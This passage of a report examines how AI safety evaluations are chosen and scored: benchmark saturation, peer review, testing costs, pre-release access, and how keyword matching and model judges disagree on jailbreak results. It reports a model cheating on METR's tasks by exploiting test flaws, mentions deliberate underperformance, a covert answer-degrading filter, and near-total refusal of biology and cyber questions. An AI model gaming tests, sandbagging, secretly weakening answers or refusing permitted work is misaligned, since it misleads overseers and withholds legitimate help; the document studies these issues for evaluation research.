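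The dated reports that Akhtar and colleagues collected could provide a better test. For each benchmark, a researcher could find when it became saturated, check whether developers still reported it a year later, and compare the results with those for benchmarks of the same age that were not yet saturated. If 40% of the first group and 80% of the second were still in use, saturation would probably explain much of what developers do. If both figures were 80%, habit or coarse filtering would be a better explanation.

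### What reviewers complain about

Peer reviewers could keep a benchmark in use by asking for results on it. The best records of these requests come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. Authors can reply to the reviews before the final decision, in a stage called the rebuttal, and reviewers can then change their scores.

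*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 74,000 reviews of over 19,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. For a sample of 4,000 papers, GPT-4o sorted the strengths and weaknesses in each review into categories. The most common complaints about experiments were weak or missing baselines (existing methods that the new one should beat), too few datasets or too narrow a domain, missing ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) and poor reproducibility.

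Weaknesses in experiments were the second most important feature in a model that predicted a reviewer's score, behind weaknesses in novelty. The model was not very accurate, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 when it used only the length of the reviewer's comments. Experiments matter to reviewers, but categories such as experiments and novelty explain only a modest part of the scores.

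A reviewer who objects to "too few datasets" may want the benchmark that everyone in the field uses, which would further entrench it as the standard. Another may want data from a new language or setting, which would make the standard benchmark less dominant. Requests for baselines more clearly favor standard benchmarks, because the easiest way to add a comparison is to use a benchmark on which the rival method already has a score.

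Some reviewers' requests don't involve benchmarks at all. *Position* (2026), which proposes rewarding good reviewers with credits, describes one paper that two reviewers at a leading conference opposed over missing experiments. They asked for a combination of two existing methods and a further study of the paper's own method, but only after the authors could no longer respond. This is only one case, but it shows that reviewers who ask for more experiments aren't necessarily asking for familiar tests.

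ICLR's review form asked for separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, along with the reviewer's confidence and an overall rating. It had no separate score for whether a safety benchmark measured the claimed harm, though a reviewer who thought it didn't could lower the soundness score. Chu and colleagues argue that peer review also fails to assess the quality of the accompanying code, so benchmark authors have little reason to maintain it.

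### Whether meeting the requests pays off

Most reviewers don't change their scores after the rebuttal. In 2025, 75% of scores stayed the same and 23% went up, compared with 81% and 17% in 2024. In 2025 the conference accepted 55.7% of papers whose average rating rose and 7.8% of those whose rating stayed the same. Part of this gap exists because papers with rising scores started higher, at 5.21 on average compared with 4.30. But a one-point increase can also decide the outcome, since the most common change was from 5 to 6, right around the borderline.

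Kargaran and colleagues also used a language model to classify the authors' replies to reviewers. Replies that clarified a point with evidence were associated with higher scores, and vague defences with unchanged ones. The link is weak, though. The coefficient was 0.23 for evidence and 0.19 for bare agreement or disagreement, and much of each could be attributed to variation between runs. The reviewer's initial score (−1.01) and the other reviewers' average (0.55) mattered far more. The study did not test new experiments separately from other kinds of evidence, so it can't show that running a requested benchmark raises a score.

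Authors may run the experiments reviewers ask for because they don't know which reply will persuade them, and a few extra days of work is worthwhile if it might get a borderline paper into a leading conference. Reviewers could therefore affect which benchmarks authors use even if meeting their requests has little effect on a paper's scores.

Reviewers' influence is harder to measure when authors run the benchmarks they expect reviewers to ask for. The more predictable a request is, the less often it will appear in reviews. A low count of requests could therefore mean either that reviewers don't care about standard benchmarks or that every author already includes them.

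Researchers could measure some of reviewers' influence on benchmark choice using ICLR's records, because the conference keeps earlier versions of papers public. They could compare the benchmarks in each submitted version with those in the final one, then check whether a reviewer had asked for the additions. If, for example, safety papers gained 100 benchmark results during review and 70 of these answered a specific request, that would be strong evidence that reviewers influence which tests appear in published papers. The comparison would still miss benchmarks that authors ran before submission because they expected reviewers to ask for them.

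Language models may be making reviewers' demands more uniform. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared human reviews of 1,441 papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences with reviews by GPT-5-mini. The model put more emphasis than the human reviewers on empirical rigour and technical implementation, and less on novelty and clarity. If newer models share this tendency, reviewers who rely on them may complain more about experiments.

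*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured how often two reviewers of the same paper raise the same problem. It divided the number of shared problems by the length of the shorter list, so lists of seven and nine problems with one in common have an overlap of 1/7, or 14%. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 reviews to 21.3% in the 2027 reviews. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as containing language-model text overlapped more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. But overlap also rose among unflagged pairs, from 10.8% to 14.5%, so flagged reviews don't account for the whole increase.

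Authors probably find a request harder to refuse when two reviewers make it. However, Gusev measured overlap across all kinds of criticism, so the extra shared points could just as easily be about unclear writing as missing benchmarks. A randomised trial at another conference, ICML 2026, is also a reason for some caution. Gusev reports that a policy allowing limited use of language models made reviews 5.5–7% longer than a ban did but left scores and decisions almost unchanged.

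These analyses cover machine learning as a whole, and safety papers may get different treatment. A reviewer might, for example, be more willing to accept private test data if publishing it could help attackers. Chu and colleagues studied safety benchmarks specifically, but their evidence is more about the benchmarks' reputations than about what reviewers request. They found no significant link between where a safety benchmark was published and how often others cited it, though a moderate link could easily go undetected in a sample of 31 papers. Of the 42 researchers they surveyed, 17 said that publication status affects a paper's influence and 21 said that it doesn't.

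### A comparison without referees

Companies publish system cards and other release documents without conference review, so these documents can be roughly compared with peer-reviewed papers. The safety datasets that developers used most in the mid-2024 count were all at least about two years old, so developers evidently kept using old academic benchmarks without having to satisfy referees. This suggests that referees are not the main reason researchers keep using old public benchmarks, because otherwise these benchmarks should be much rarer in release documents.

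The value of comparing new results with existing ones explains both cases better. Anthropic kept its old measures for the RNA design test partly for consistency with earlier system cards. An academic keeps an old jailbreak benchmark because rival methods already have scores on it. Switching to a better test would mean giving up these comparisons or rerunning the earlier models and methods on the new test.

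The two kinds of document probably differ most in their use of private testing. In most of the 2024 releases with a safety result, the developer used undisclosed data, whereas 27 of the 31 academic safety benchmarks had a public repository. Referees may be part of the reason, since they can reasonably object to a result that nobody can check. But academics also want others to use and cite their benchmarks, which would be a reason to publish the data even without referees, while companies get less from outside use of their tests.

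Companies and universities don't choose their tests independently, which makes the comparison less clear. Many company researchers trained in universities and still publish papers, so they may carry habits they learned from referees into system cards. Companies probably influence academic researchers too. Four of the researchers surveyed by Chu and colleagues said that blog posts from major laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic can substantially raise a benchmark's visibility. An old benchmark's presence in a system card is therefore moderate evidence that referees aren't needed to keep it in use, but they may still have helped make it standard.

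## What evaluations cost and who has access to run them

University researchers and company staff share many habits but differ greatly in how much they can spend and which versions of a model they can test. Evidence on spending has improved since 2025 because several groups now publish the price of each test run. Most of these prices are for tests of general ability, such as fixing software bugs or finding information online. Safety tests of agents also require a model to work through many steps, so their computing costs should be broadly similar.

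### What one run costs

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at individual tasks for about $40,000. The cheapest benchmark, which covers scientific data analysis, cost an average of $13 per run, meaning one agent's pass through all the tasks. The most expensive, Online Mind2Web, has 300 web tasks and averaged over $450 per run. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on it because they expected to pay about $20,000. That estimate probably covers four runs of about $5,000 each, since they were testing Opus 4.1 with and without extended reasoning and used two scaffolds on this benchmark (a scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control logic around a model).

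Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, put the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. The price table lists only seven, but their medians add up to $790. Costs varied widely between runs. A run of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost a median of $140 and a maximum of $2,829.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 prices for Claude 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) adds cost estimates for tests in which an agent trains models or reproduces research, though these use older models.

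| Test | What one run covers | Price of one run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer service tasks | $22 (median) | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $163 (median) | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software problems | $715–935 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 software problems | $641–2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
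| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |

Testing the newest model generally doesn't get cheaper each year, even though computing does. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. If both trends continued, a test that costs $1,000 today would cost $100–200 next year on a model of the same ability and $3,000–18,000 on next year's best model.

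The second trend may not hold everywhere. In June 2026 the three leading models cost between $1.43 and $1.87 per problem on the full SWE-bench Verified, compared with a median of $3.26 for the mostly older models in Ndzomga's data. The comparison is imperfect because the scaffolds differed, but it suggests that some tests of leading models have stayed affordable.

Safety testers usually have to pay the higher early price because they want to find a dangerous ability before it becomes cheap and widespread. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, makes this argument and estimates that thorough, timely evaluation could cost millions of dollars a year.

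### What a small budget does to a study

The computing cost of a study is a product of five numbers:

total cost = models × benchmarks × settings × repeats × price per run

Ndzomga's data cover 242 runs that cost about $46,000, or $190 each. At that price, a study of six models on four benchmarks, with two settings and five repeats, needs 240 runs and costs about the same. A researcher with $5,000 can afford 26 runs, enough to test the six models once on each benchmark in one setting.

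Running each task once instead of repeating it makes the results much less certain. If an agent solves 30 of 50 tasks in a single run, and chance plays a large part in each result, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Five runs would cut it to about 3. Even Kapoor and colleagues mostly ran each combination of model and scaffold once, and Hugging Face calculates that eight runs of each would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Repeats matter even more when a failure would be dangerous. On one customer service benchmark, an agent that succeeded in 60% of single runs got the same task right in all eight runs only 25% of the time.

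The researcher could keep the repeats by testing an older, cheaper model, or by replacing the agent tasks with written questions, which are cheap to run. For example, one experiment in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), a study of how language models revise their decisions, used 2,937 calls to commercial models and cost $17.28, or about 0.6 cents a call. At that price, the $190 for an average agent run would pay for about 32,000 calls.

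The same study, from November 2026, ran its main tests of open-weight models on a single GPU, a processor used for AI. It tested two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and each took about a day. The researchers also sent short questions to commercial models over the internet, which they could do on a small budget.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A researcher with those resources could just about run *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use computers. Its local experiments took 672 GPU-hours on a server with four GPUs, or one week of continuous use. Its fees for commercial models came to about 5,000 yuan (roughly $700), less than the cost of one run of SWE-bench Verified on a leading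 model.

LPS-Bench kept within this budget partly by giving the agents simulated tools and stopping each attempt after 100 steps. It also accessed GPT, Gemini and Claude models through third-party services, so the exact versions that answered could not be verified. Researchers can test commercial agents cheaply this way, but the tests may be less realistic and the results harder to repeat.

No one seems to have made a broad count of which models safety papers test, or how often money decided the choice. The closest evidence is *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations that natural language processing researchers acknowledge in their work. High financial cost appeared in 1,026 papers, or 6.39% of the total. In one, the researchers reported using only GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as automated judges on some datasets because their budget was limited.

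The 6.39% is a poor estimate of how often cost affects a study. Researchers choose which limitations to mention, and many may consider a small budget too ordinary to report, but the category also includes methods that would be expensive for somebody else to use. Records of computing use are too patchy to give a better estimate. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) checked 240 papers that named their GPUs and found that only 92 gave any indication of how much computing they had used.

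### Experts, participants and secret vulnerabilities

Computing can be a small part of the cost when a test needs people. Hugging Face estimates that a single pass through RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering tasks, costs between $140 and $840 in GPU time. To compare models with people, METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts, with a limit of eight hours each. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the maximum of 568 hours would cost $56,800. METR had to collect this baseline only once, but an uplift trial needs new participants each time.

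Companies rarely publish what their uplift trials cost. In a hypothetical trial, paying 100 novices $30 an hour for 40 hours would cost $120,000. A hands-on biology trial would also need a secure laboratory, trained supervisors and a safety review, and would take participants weeks to complete. Paying for more computing can speed up a benchmark but not a cell culture.

*What Limits Us?* found 862 papers that mentioned a bottleneck in human labour or annotation, nearly as many as mentioned money. Automated judges avoid much of this labour, but they can be expensive. Grading one run of PaperBench costs about $1,320 with the small model o3-mini. With the larger o1, it would cost about $16,600, twice the $8,000 it takes to produce the work being graded.

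Cyber tests can require unpublished software flaws, which are expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the evaluation company EquiStamp had received a request for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would exploit serious flaws of this kind. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that governments such as Russia's and North Korea's bid up the price. A benchmark with ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a model. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself. Using those flaws would be cheaper, but the test would then contain only flaws that a model could find.

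### Days available before release

Time can limit evaluations even when money doesn't. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving evaluators days to test its new models. City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, compared this with six months for GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", according to TechBriefly (2025).

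miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen checked some of it, but the entries quote the original documents.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
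| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks, depending on the document |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
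| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These times are short, but they don't show a steady decline, since METR had longer with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5. The six months for GPT-4 may not be comparable, because OpenAI's system card gives the month it began recruiting experts but not how long each had access. In July 2026, though, some testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

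Short access periods limit which methods evaluators can use. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can use basic prompting, red teaming and public benchmarks, but usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one, build a scaffold for the model or rerun a test that failed. Apollo Research, for example, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken too long.

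Usage limits make the problem worse. Testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can send through it. A hypothetical evaluator who needs 500 two-hour attempts and can run ten at once needs 100 hours, or just over four days of continuous running. The evaluator couldn't finish in three days, even with unlimited funds.

### What different kinds of access allow

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access also gives the tester some technical information, such as the probability the model gave each word, and may allow them to train the model further on new data. White-box access lets a tester inspect and change the model's internal activity. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has white-box access, so academics have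 a good reason to study open-weight models such as Llama even when they could afford a commercial model.

More access to a model mainly helps testers interpret its failures. A model may fail a biology task because it lacks the knowledge, refuses, or deliberately underperforms. Testing a version without safeguards removes most of the refusals. The model's raw reasoning can help distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability, and further training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Companies have security reasons to limit this access, since an outsider could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards.

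OpenAI says it has given outside testers early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, direct access to the model's reasoning. In June 2026, METR (2026) received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, along with its raw reasoning and information about internal incidents.

Even with this much access, METR didn't get a usable measurement. It was estimating the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust, and relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond competing models.

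Access on these terms also compromises a tester's independence. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

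Some evaluators now assess more than a single model before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May 2026 the US government signed its own testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A university group can't easily get access like this, even with a large grant.

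### The filters in Claude Fable 5

The release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 showed how much outside testers depend on knowing which model has answered. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that one paragraph of the 319-page system card described a hidden safeguard. When the model detected a request about building advanced AI models, it would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without telling the user. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

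Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling" and described Anthropic as "anti-science". Other critics said a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse. The hidden restriction also created a serious measurement problem for evaluators, because they can count visible refusals separately, but a deliberately weakened answer looks like a lack of ability.

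The affected requests weren't spread evenly, so the 0.03% figure is less reassuring than it looks. The filter would hardly have affected an outside test of general knowledge, but a test of whether the model could speed up AI research might have triggered it on many tasks. Anthropic has a safety threshold for that capability.

Anthropic reversed the decision within about a day. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. On 11 June Anthropic updated the system card. The revised safeguard switches the request to an older Opus model and notifies the user in Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic also wrote that the filter narrowly targets work such as large-scale training systems and chip design, and shouldn't affect most AI research.

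Visible filters still caused trouble for outside testers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the score was 93.18% when the older model answered the refused questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, so neither score measures what Fable 5 knows. Mythos 5, the version without these safeguards, was available only to selected partners.

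The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions. The foundation could presumably have afforded the tests, so the terms of access seem to be why it declined.

### Whether cost decides the method

Even the richest companies don't use the most expensive method for every risk, so computing costs can't be the deciding factor. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes biology tests with human participants, a paid bounty for outsiders who found weaknesses in its cyber safeguards, and the cheap bias benchmark BBQ. Anthropic used BBQ even though it had full access to its own models and could have paid for a study of how biased answers affect real users.

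Computing for agent benchmarks also costs little for a company of this size. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million. Running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard study eight times would cost $320,000, less than 1% of that. Staff time, expert participants and days in the release schedule are scarcer and may well limit the evaluations a company runs.

A company with limited staff might reserve its most expensive methods for the harms it considers worst. That would fit Anthropic's choices fairly well. Cost would then determine only how many risks get those tests, and the choice of risks would depend on how the company views the threats.

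Computing costs and access explain much more about outside testers' choices. Kapoor and colleagues left out a model because of its price, Apollo lacked the time to develop its experiments, and Vals AI couldn't get past a model's refusals. However, better access doesn't always lead to a new method. METR had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and still started with its existing set of software tasks, perhaps because the evaluation was too short to build a new one.

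Another way to test the explanation is to see what happens when costs fall. Researchers have known for several years how to shorten benchmarks made of written questions. Hugging Face describes one method that estimates a model's score on MMLU from 100 questions instead of 14,000, with an error of about 2%. Other researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a collection of benchmarks, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping the ranking of models nearly the same.

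Agent tests are harder to shorten. Ndzomga proposes running only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44–70% of tasks and largely preserves the ranking. The shortened test predicts actual scores much less reliably, especially for agents with a new scaffold. The ranking is enough for a leaderboard, but a developer may need to know whether a model exceeds a fixed danger level. The filter also removes the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, and success on one of those could be the first sign of a new dangerous ability.

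Shi and colleagues stop an agent's attempt early, once a small program trained on earlier agents' attempts can predict the result with high confidence. This saves 13–26% of the steps, and 89–97% of the predictions are correct. For safety tests, the errors could matter more than the savings. An agent might behave well for 40 steps and do something harmful on the 41st, and a program trained on older agents might not predict it. The savings are also modest, since if the cost falls by 26%, a budget for five runs pays for between six and seven.

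Both of these methods date from 2026, so it's too early to judge whether they have changed practice. Some outsiders have already adopted simpler ways to save money. Kapoor and colleagues used a version of SWE-bench Verified with 50 problems instead of 500, although the public leaderboard from which Shi and colleagues took their prices still uses all 500. OpenAI also made a cheaper version of PaperBench because, according to Hugging Face, so many groups couldn't afford the original. It costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500, but it grades only the agent's code, not whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

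## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the scoring

A cheaper grading method can change a test's result. Researchers can measure this effect directly by saving a model's answers and scoring them in several ways. Scoring is therefore one of the few choices in safety testing with good experimental evidence about its effects.

### Four ways to score an answer

In a refusal or misuse test, the tester sends a model harmful requests and reports how many it answers. With keyword matching, a script looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as harmful. A trained classifier is a model that scores responses after training on answers labelled by people. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that follows written scoring instructions. Human raters read the answers and score them.

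*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared the automated methods on a benchmark of 440 harmful requests, using more than 7,000 human labels. It measured each method's agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, shown here as a percentage, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Scoring method | Agreement with people | Time to score 440 answers | Typical weakness |
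|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 37.3 | Almost none | Counts nonsense and evasive answers as harmful |
| Classifiers built for other projects | 36.0–60.6 | 13–26 seconds | May use a different definition of harm |
| Small models trained on this benchmark's labels | 80.8–81.2 | 10–14 seconds | May do worse on other data |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 78.9 | About 260 seconds | Depends on the instructions; the provider may change the model |

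Human raters are much more expensive than GPT-4o. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a study that paid raters $27.50 an hour. At that rate, if three raters each spent a minute on every answer, scoring 440 answers would take 22 hours and cost $605. Xie and colleagues put the cost with GPT-4o at up to about $3. For the 56 models they tested, the total would be roughly $34,000 with human raters and up to about $170 with GPT-4o.

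Keyword matching is cheaper still, but it makes many more mistakes. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared it with a GPT-4 judge on 100 answers labelled by three experts. Both methods missed 13.2% of the harmful answers, but keyword matching wrongly flagged 53.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. These rates imply that the experts labelled 38 answers harmful, while keyword matching flagged 66 and GPT-4 flagged 36.

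### Why automated judges became the default

Ran and colleagues reviewed about 90 papers on jailbreaks from May 2023 to April 2024. Human rating was a leading method at first but fell to third place, behind chat-model judges and keyword matching. Ran and colleagues attribute the decline to the time and money that human rating takes. In June 2026, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues) described language models as the main way to evaluate safety at scale.

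Researchers sometimes explain why they chose a particular judge. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the team behind the JailbreakBench benchmark found that GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B judged about equally well. The team chose Llama because GPT-4 was expensive and OpenAI could change it, whereas anyone can rerun a model with open weights. They also barred people who submitted attacks or defences from using the benchmark's judge, so that nobody could tune a method to score well with it.

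*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* chose GPT-4 as its judge for accuracy. Accuracy is a good reason to prefer GPT-4 to keyword matching, but it doesn't explain why a paper from August 2026 used the June 2023 version. Convention seems a likely explanation, perhaps because many earlier papers had used the same judge.

### The same requests under three scoring methods

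*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 harmful requests and eight classes of inputs designed to get past safeguards. It scored the results with keyword matching, a trained classifier and a Qwen3-30B judge.

The Qwen3 judge followed instructions from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which aim to measure how useful an answer would be to someone with harmful goals. It first decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5:

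score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

A refusal is coded as 1 and makes the score zero. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. An answer rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and counts, while one rated 3 and 3 scores 0.5 and doesn't.

For one class of inputs, keyword matching counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), the classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and the Qwen3 judge counted four (2.7%). This class ranked first of the eight under the first two methods and last under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 only restated the request, which contains no refusal phrase but gives no help.

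The three methods can't be arranged from lenient to strict. For another class of inputs, the classifier counted no successes and the Qwen3 judge counted 56 out of 150. The ranking of the models was more stable than the ranking of the inputs. Under all three methods, Vicuna was the most vulnerable model and Llama 2 the least, on average across the eight classes.

Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment or claim statistical significance, and nobody had independently checked their judge in this setting. They also did not fully explain which answers each method scored when a model had produced several. Still, a gap of 93 percentage points is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

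### What happens after 100 attempts

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, unchanged. They counted a request as a success if any of its 100 answers passed. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 100%, the classifier 80% and the Qwen3 judge 50%. An informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%. With a single answer per request, all three automated methods had given 0%.

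If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1% and K = 100, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. A model that almost always refuses can therefore fail most requests if a user keeps asking. The same formula applies to scoring errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model would also appear to fail about 63% of requests after 100 attempts.

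*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. For each request, they had selected the best of 392 answers from their own method but taken only one from the rival. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. The researchers' method may still have been better, but the difference between the two reported rates doesn't show that it was.

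### How often evaluators agree with people

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six widely used evaluators on two sets of human-labelled answers. JailbreakQR contains 400 answers, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva contains 330 answers that weren't outright refusals, and people labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. Five of the evaluators need a general-purpose judge, and Mu gave them all the same one. The sixth, HarmBench, has its own trained classifier.

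JADES, an evaluator that splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately, matched human judgments most often on both sets, with 92.3% agreement on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. HarmBench reached 88.3% on JailbreakQR and came third on JailMeter-Eva. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar did noticeably worse on both.

On JailMeter-Eva, an evaluator that labelled every answer a failure would agree with people 77.9% of the time, so JailbreakBench's 85.5% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench flagged about 85 answers as successes, of which people agreed on only 55, and missed another 18 successes. Because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out, the overall success rate it measured would have been 26%, close to the human figure of 22%.

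JADES and JailMeter each came from the same work as one of the two datasets, which could have given them an advantage. This probably doesn't explain JADES's lead, because it also did best on the other team's data. The human labels are imperfect too, since JailbreakQR's three annotators agreed well but not completely (0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to test four common judges and found that they did only slightly better than chance. HarmBench's classifier, which did well in Mu's comparison, was 45% accurate in one setting.

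The difference probably comes largely from the choice of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. One of its attack methods also tried each request up to 10,000 times, so scoring errors had many chances to be counted as successes. The near-chance result therefore applies to hard cases and doesn't mean judges are wrong about half of all answers.

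### Apologies, answer order and wording

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether superficial features sway 11 language models used as judges. They showed each judge two copies of an answer, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The right response was a tie, because the harmful content was the same. But most judges preferred the copy with the apology, which swayed the most susceptible judge by up to 98%.

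The effects were smaller in a more realistic test that compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to one model's answers changed how often it won by at most 15 percentage points. The order of the answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points for one judge. Testers can largely cancel this effect by presenting every pair in both orders. Juries of several judges reduced the bias from superficial features but didn't remove it.

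The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) saved six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 sets of instructions that defined harm the same way. The measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 but varied by only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1. The rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests and by at most 5.4 points for any other category, including 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests.

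Changing the judge doesn't always matter this much. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand and respond to physical risks, rescored five models' answers with two other judges. No score changed by more than 1.5 points, and the only changes in ranking were among three models with similar scores. All the judges had the same reference answers and detailed criteria. By contrast, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that pairs of judges scoring the same items agreed on only 63% to 88% of them. Detailed criteria probably help judges agree, though the two studies also differed in their tasks and judges.

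A company might try to fix disagreements by giving its usage policy to the judge. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but rarely changed their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with their existing one. A judge may therefore apply its developer's definition of harm even when the tester has supplied a different one.

### How two scoring rules reverse a ranking

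Suppose two hypothetical models each receive 100 harmful requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear refusals | 70 | 40 |
| Vague or useless answers | 10 | 50 |
| Useful harmful answers | 20 | 10 |
| Failure rate under keyword matching | 30% | 60% |
| Failure rate when only useful answers count | 20% | 10% |

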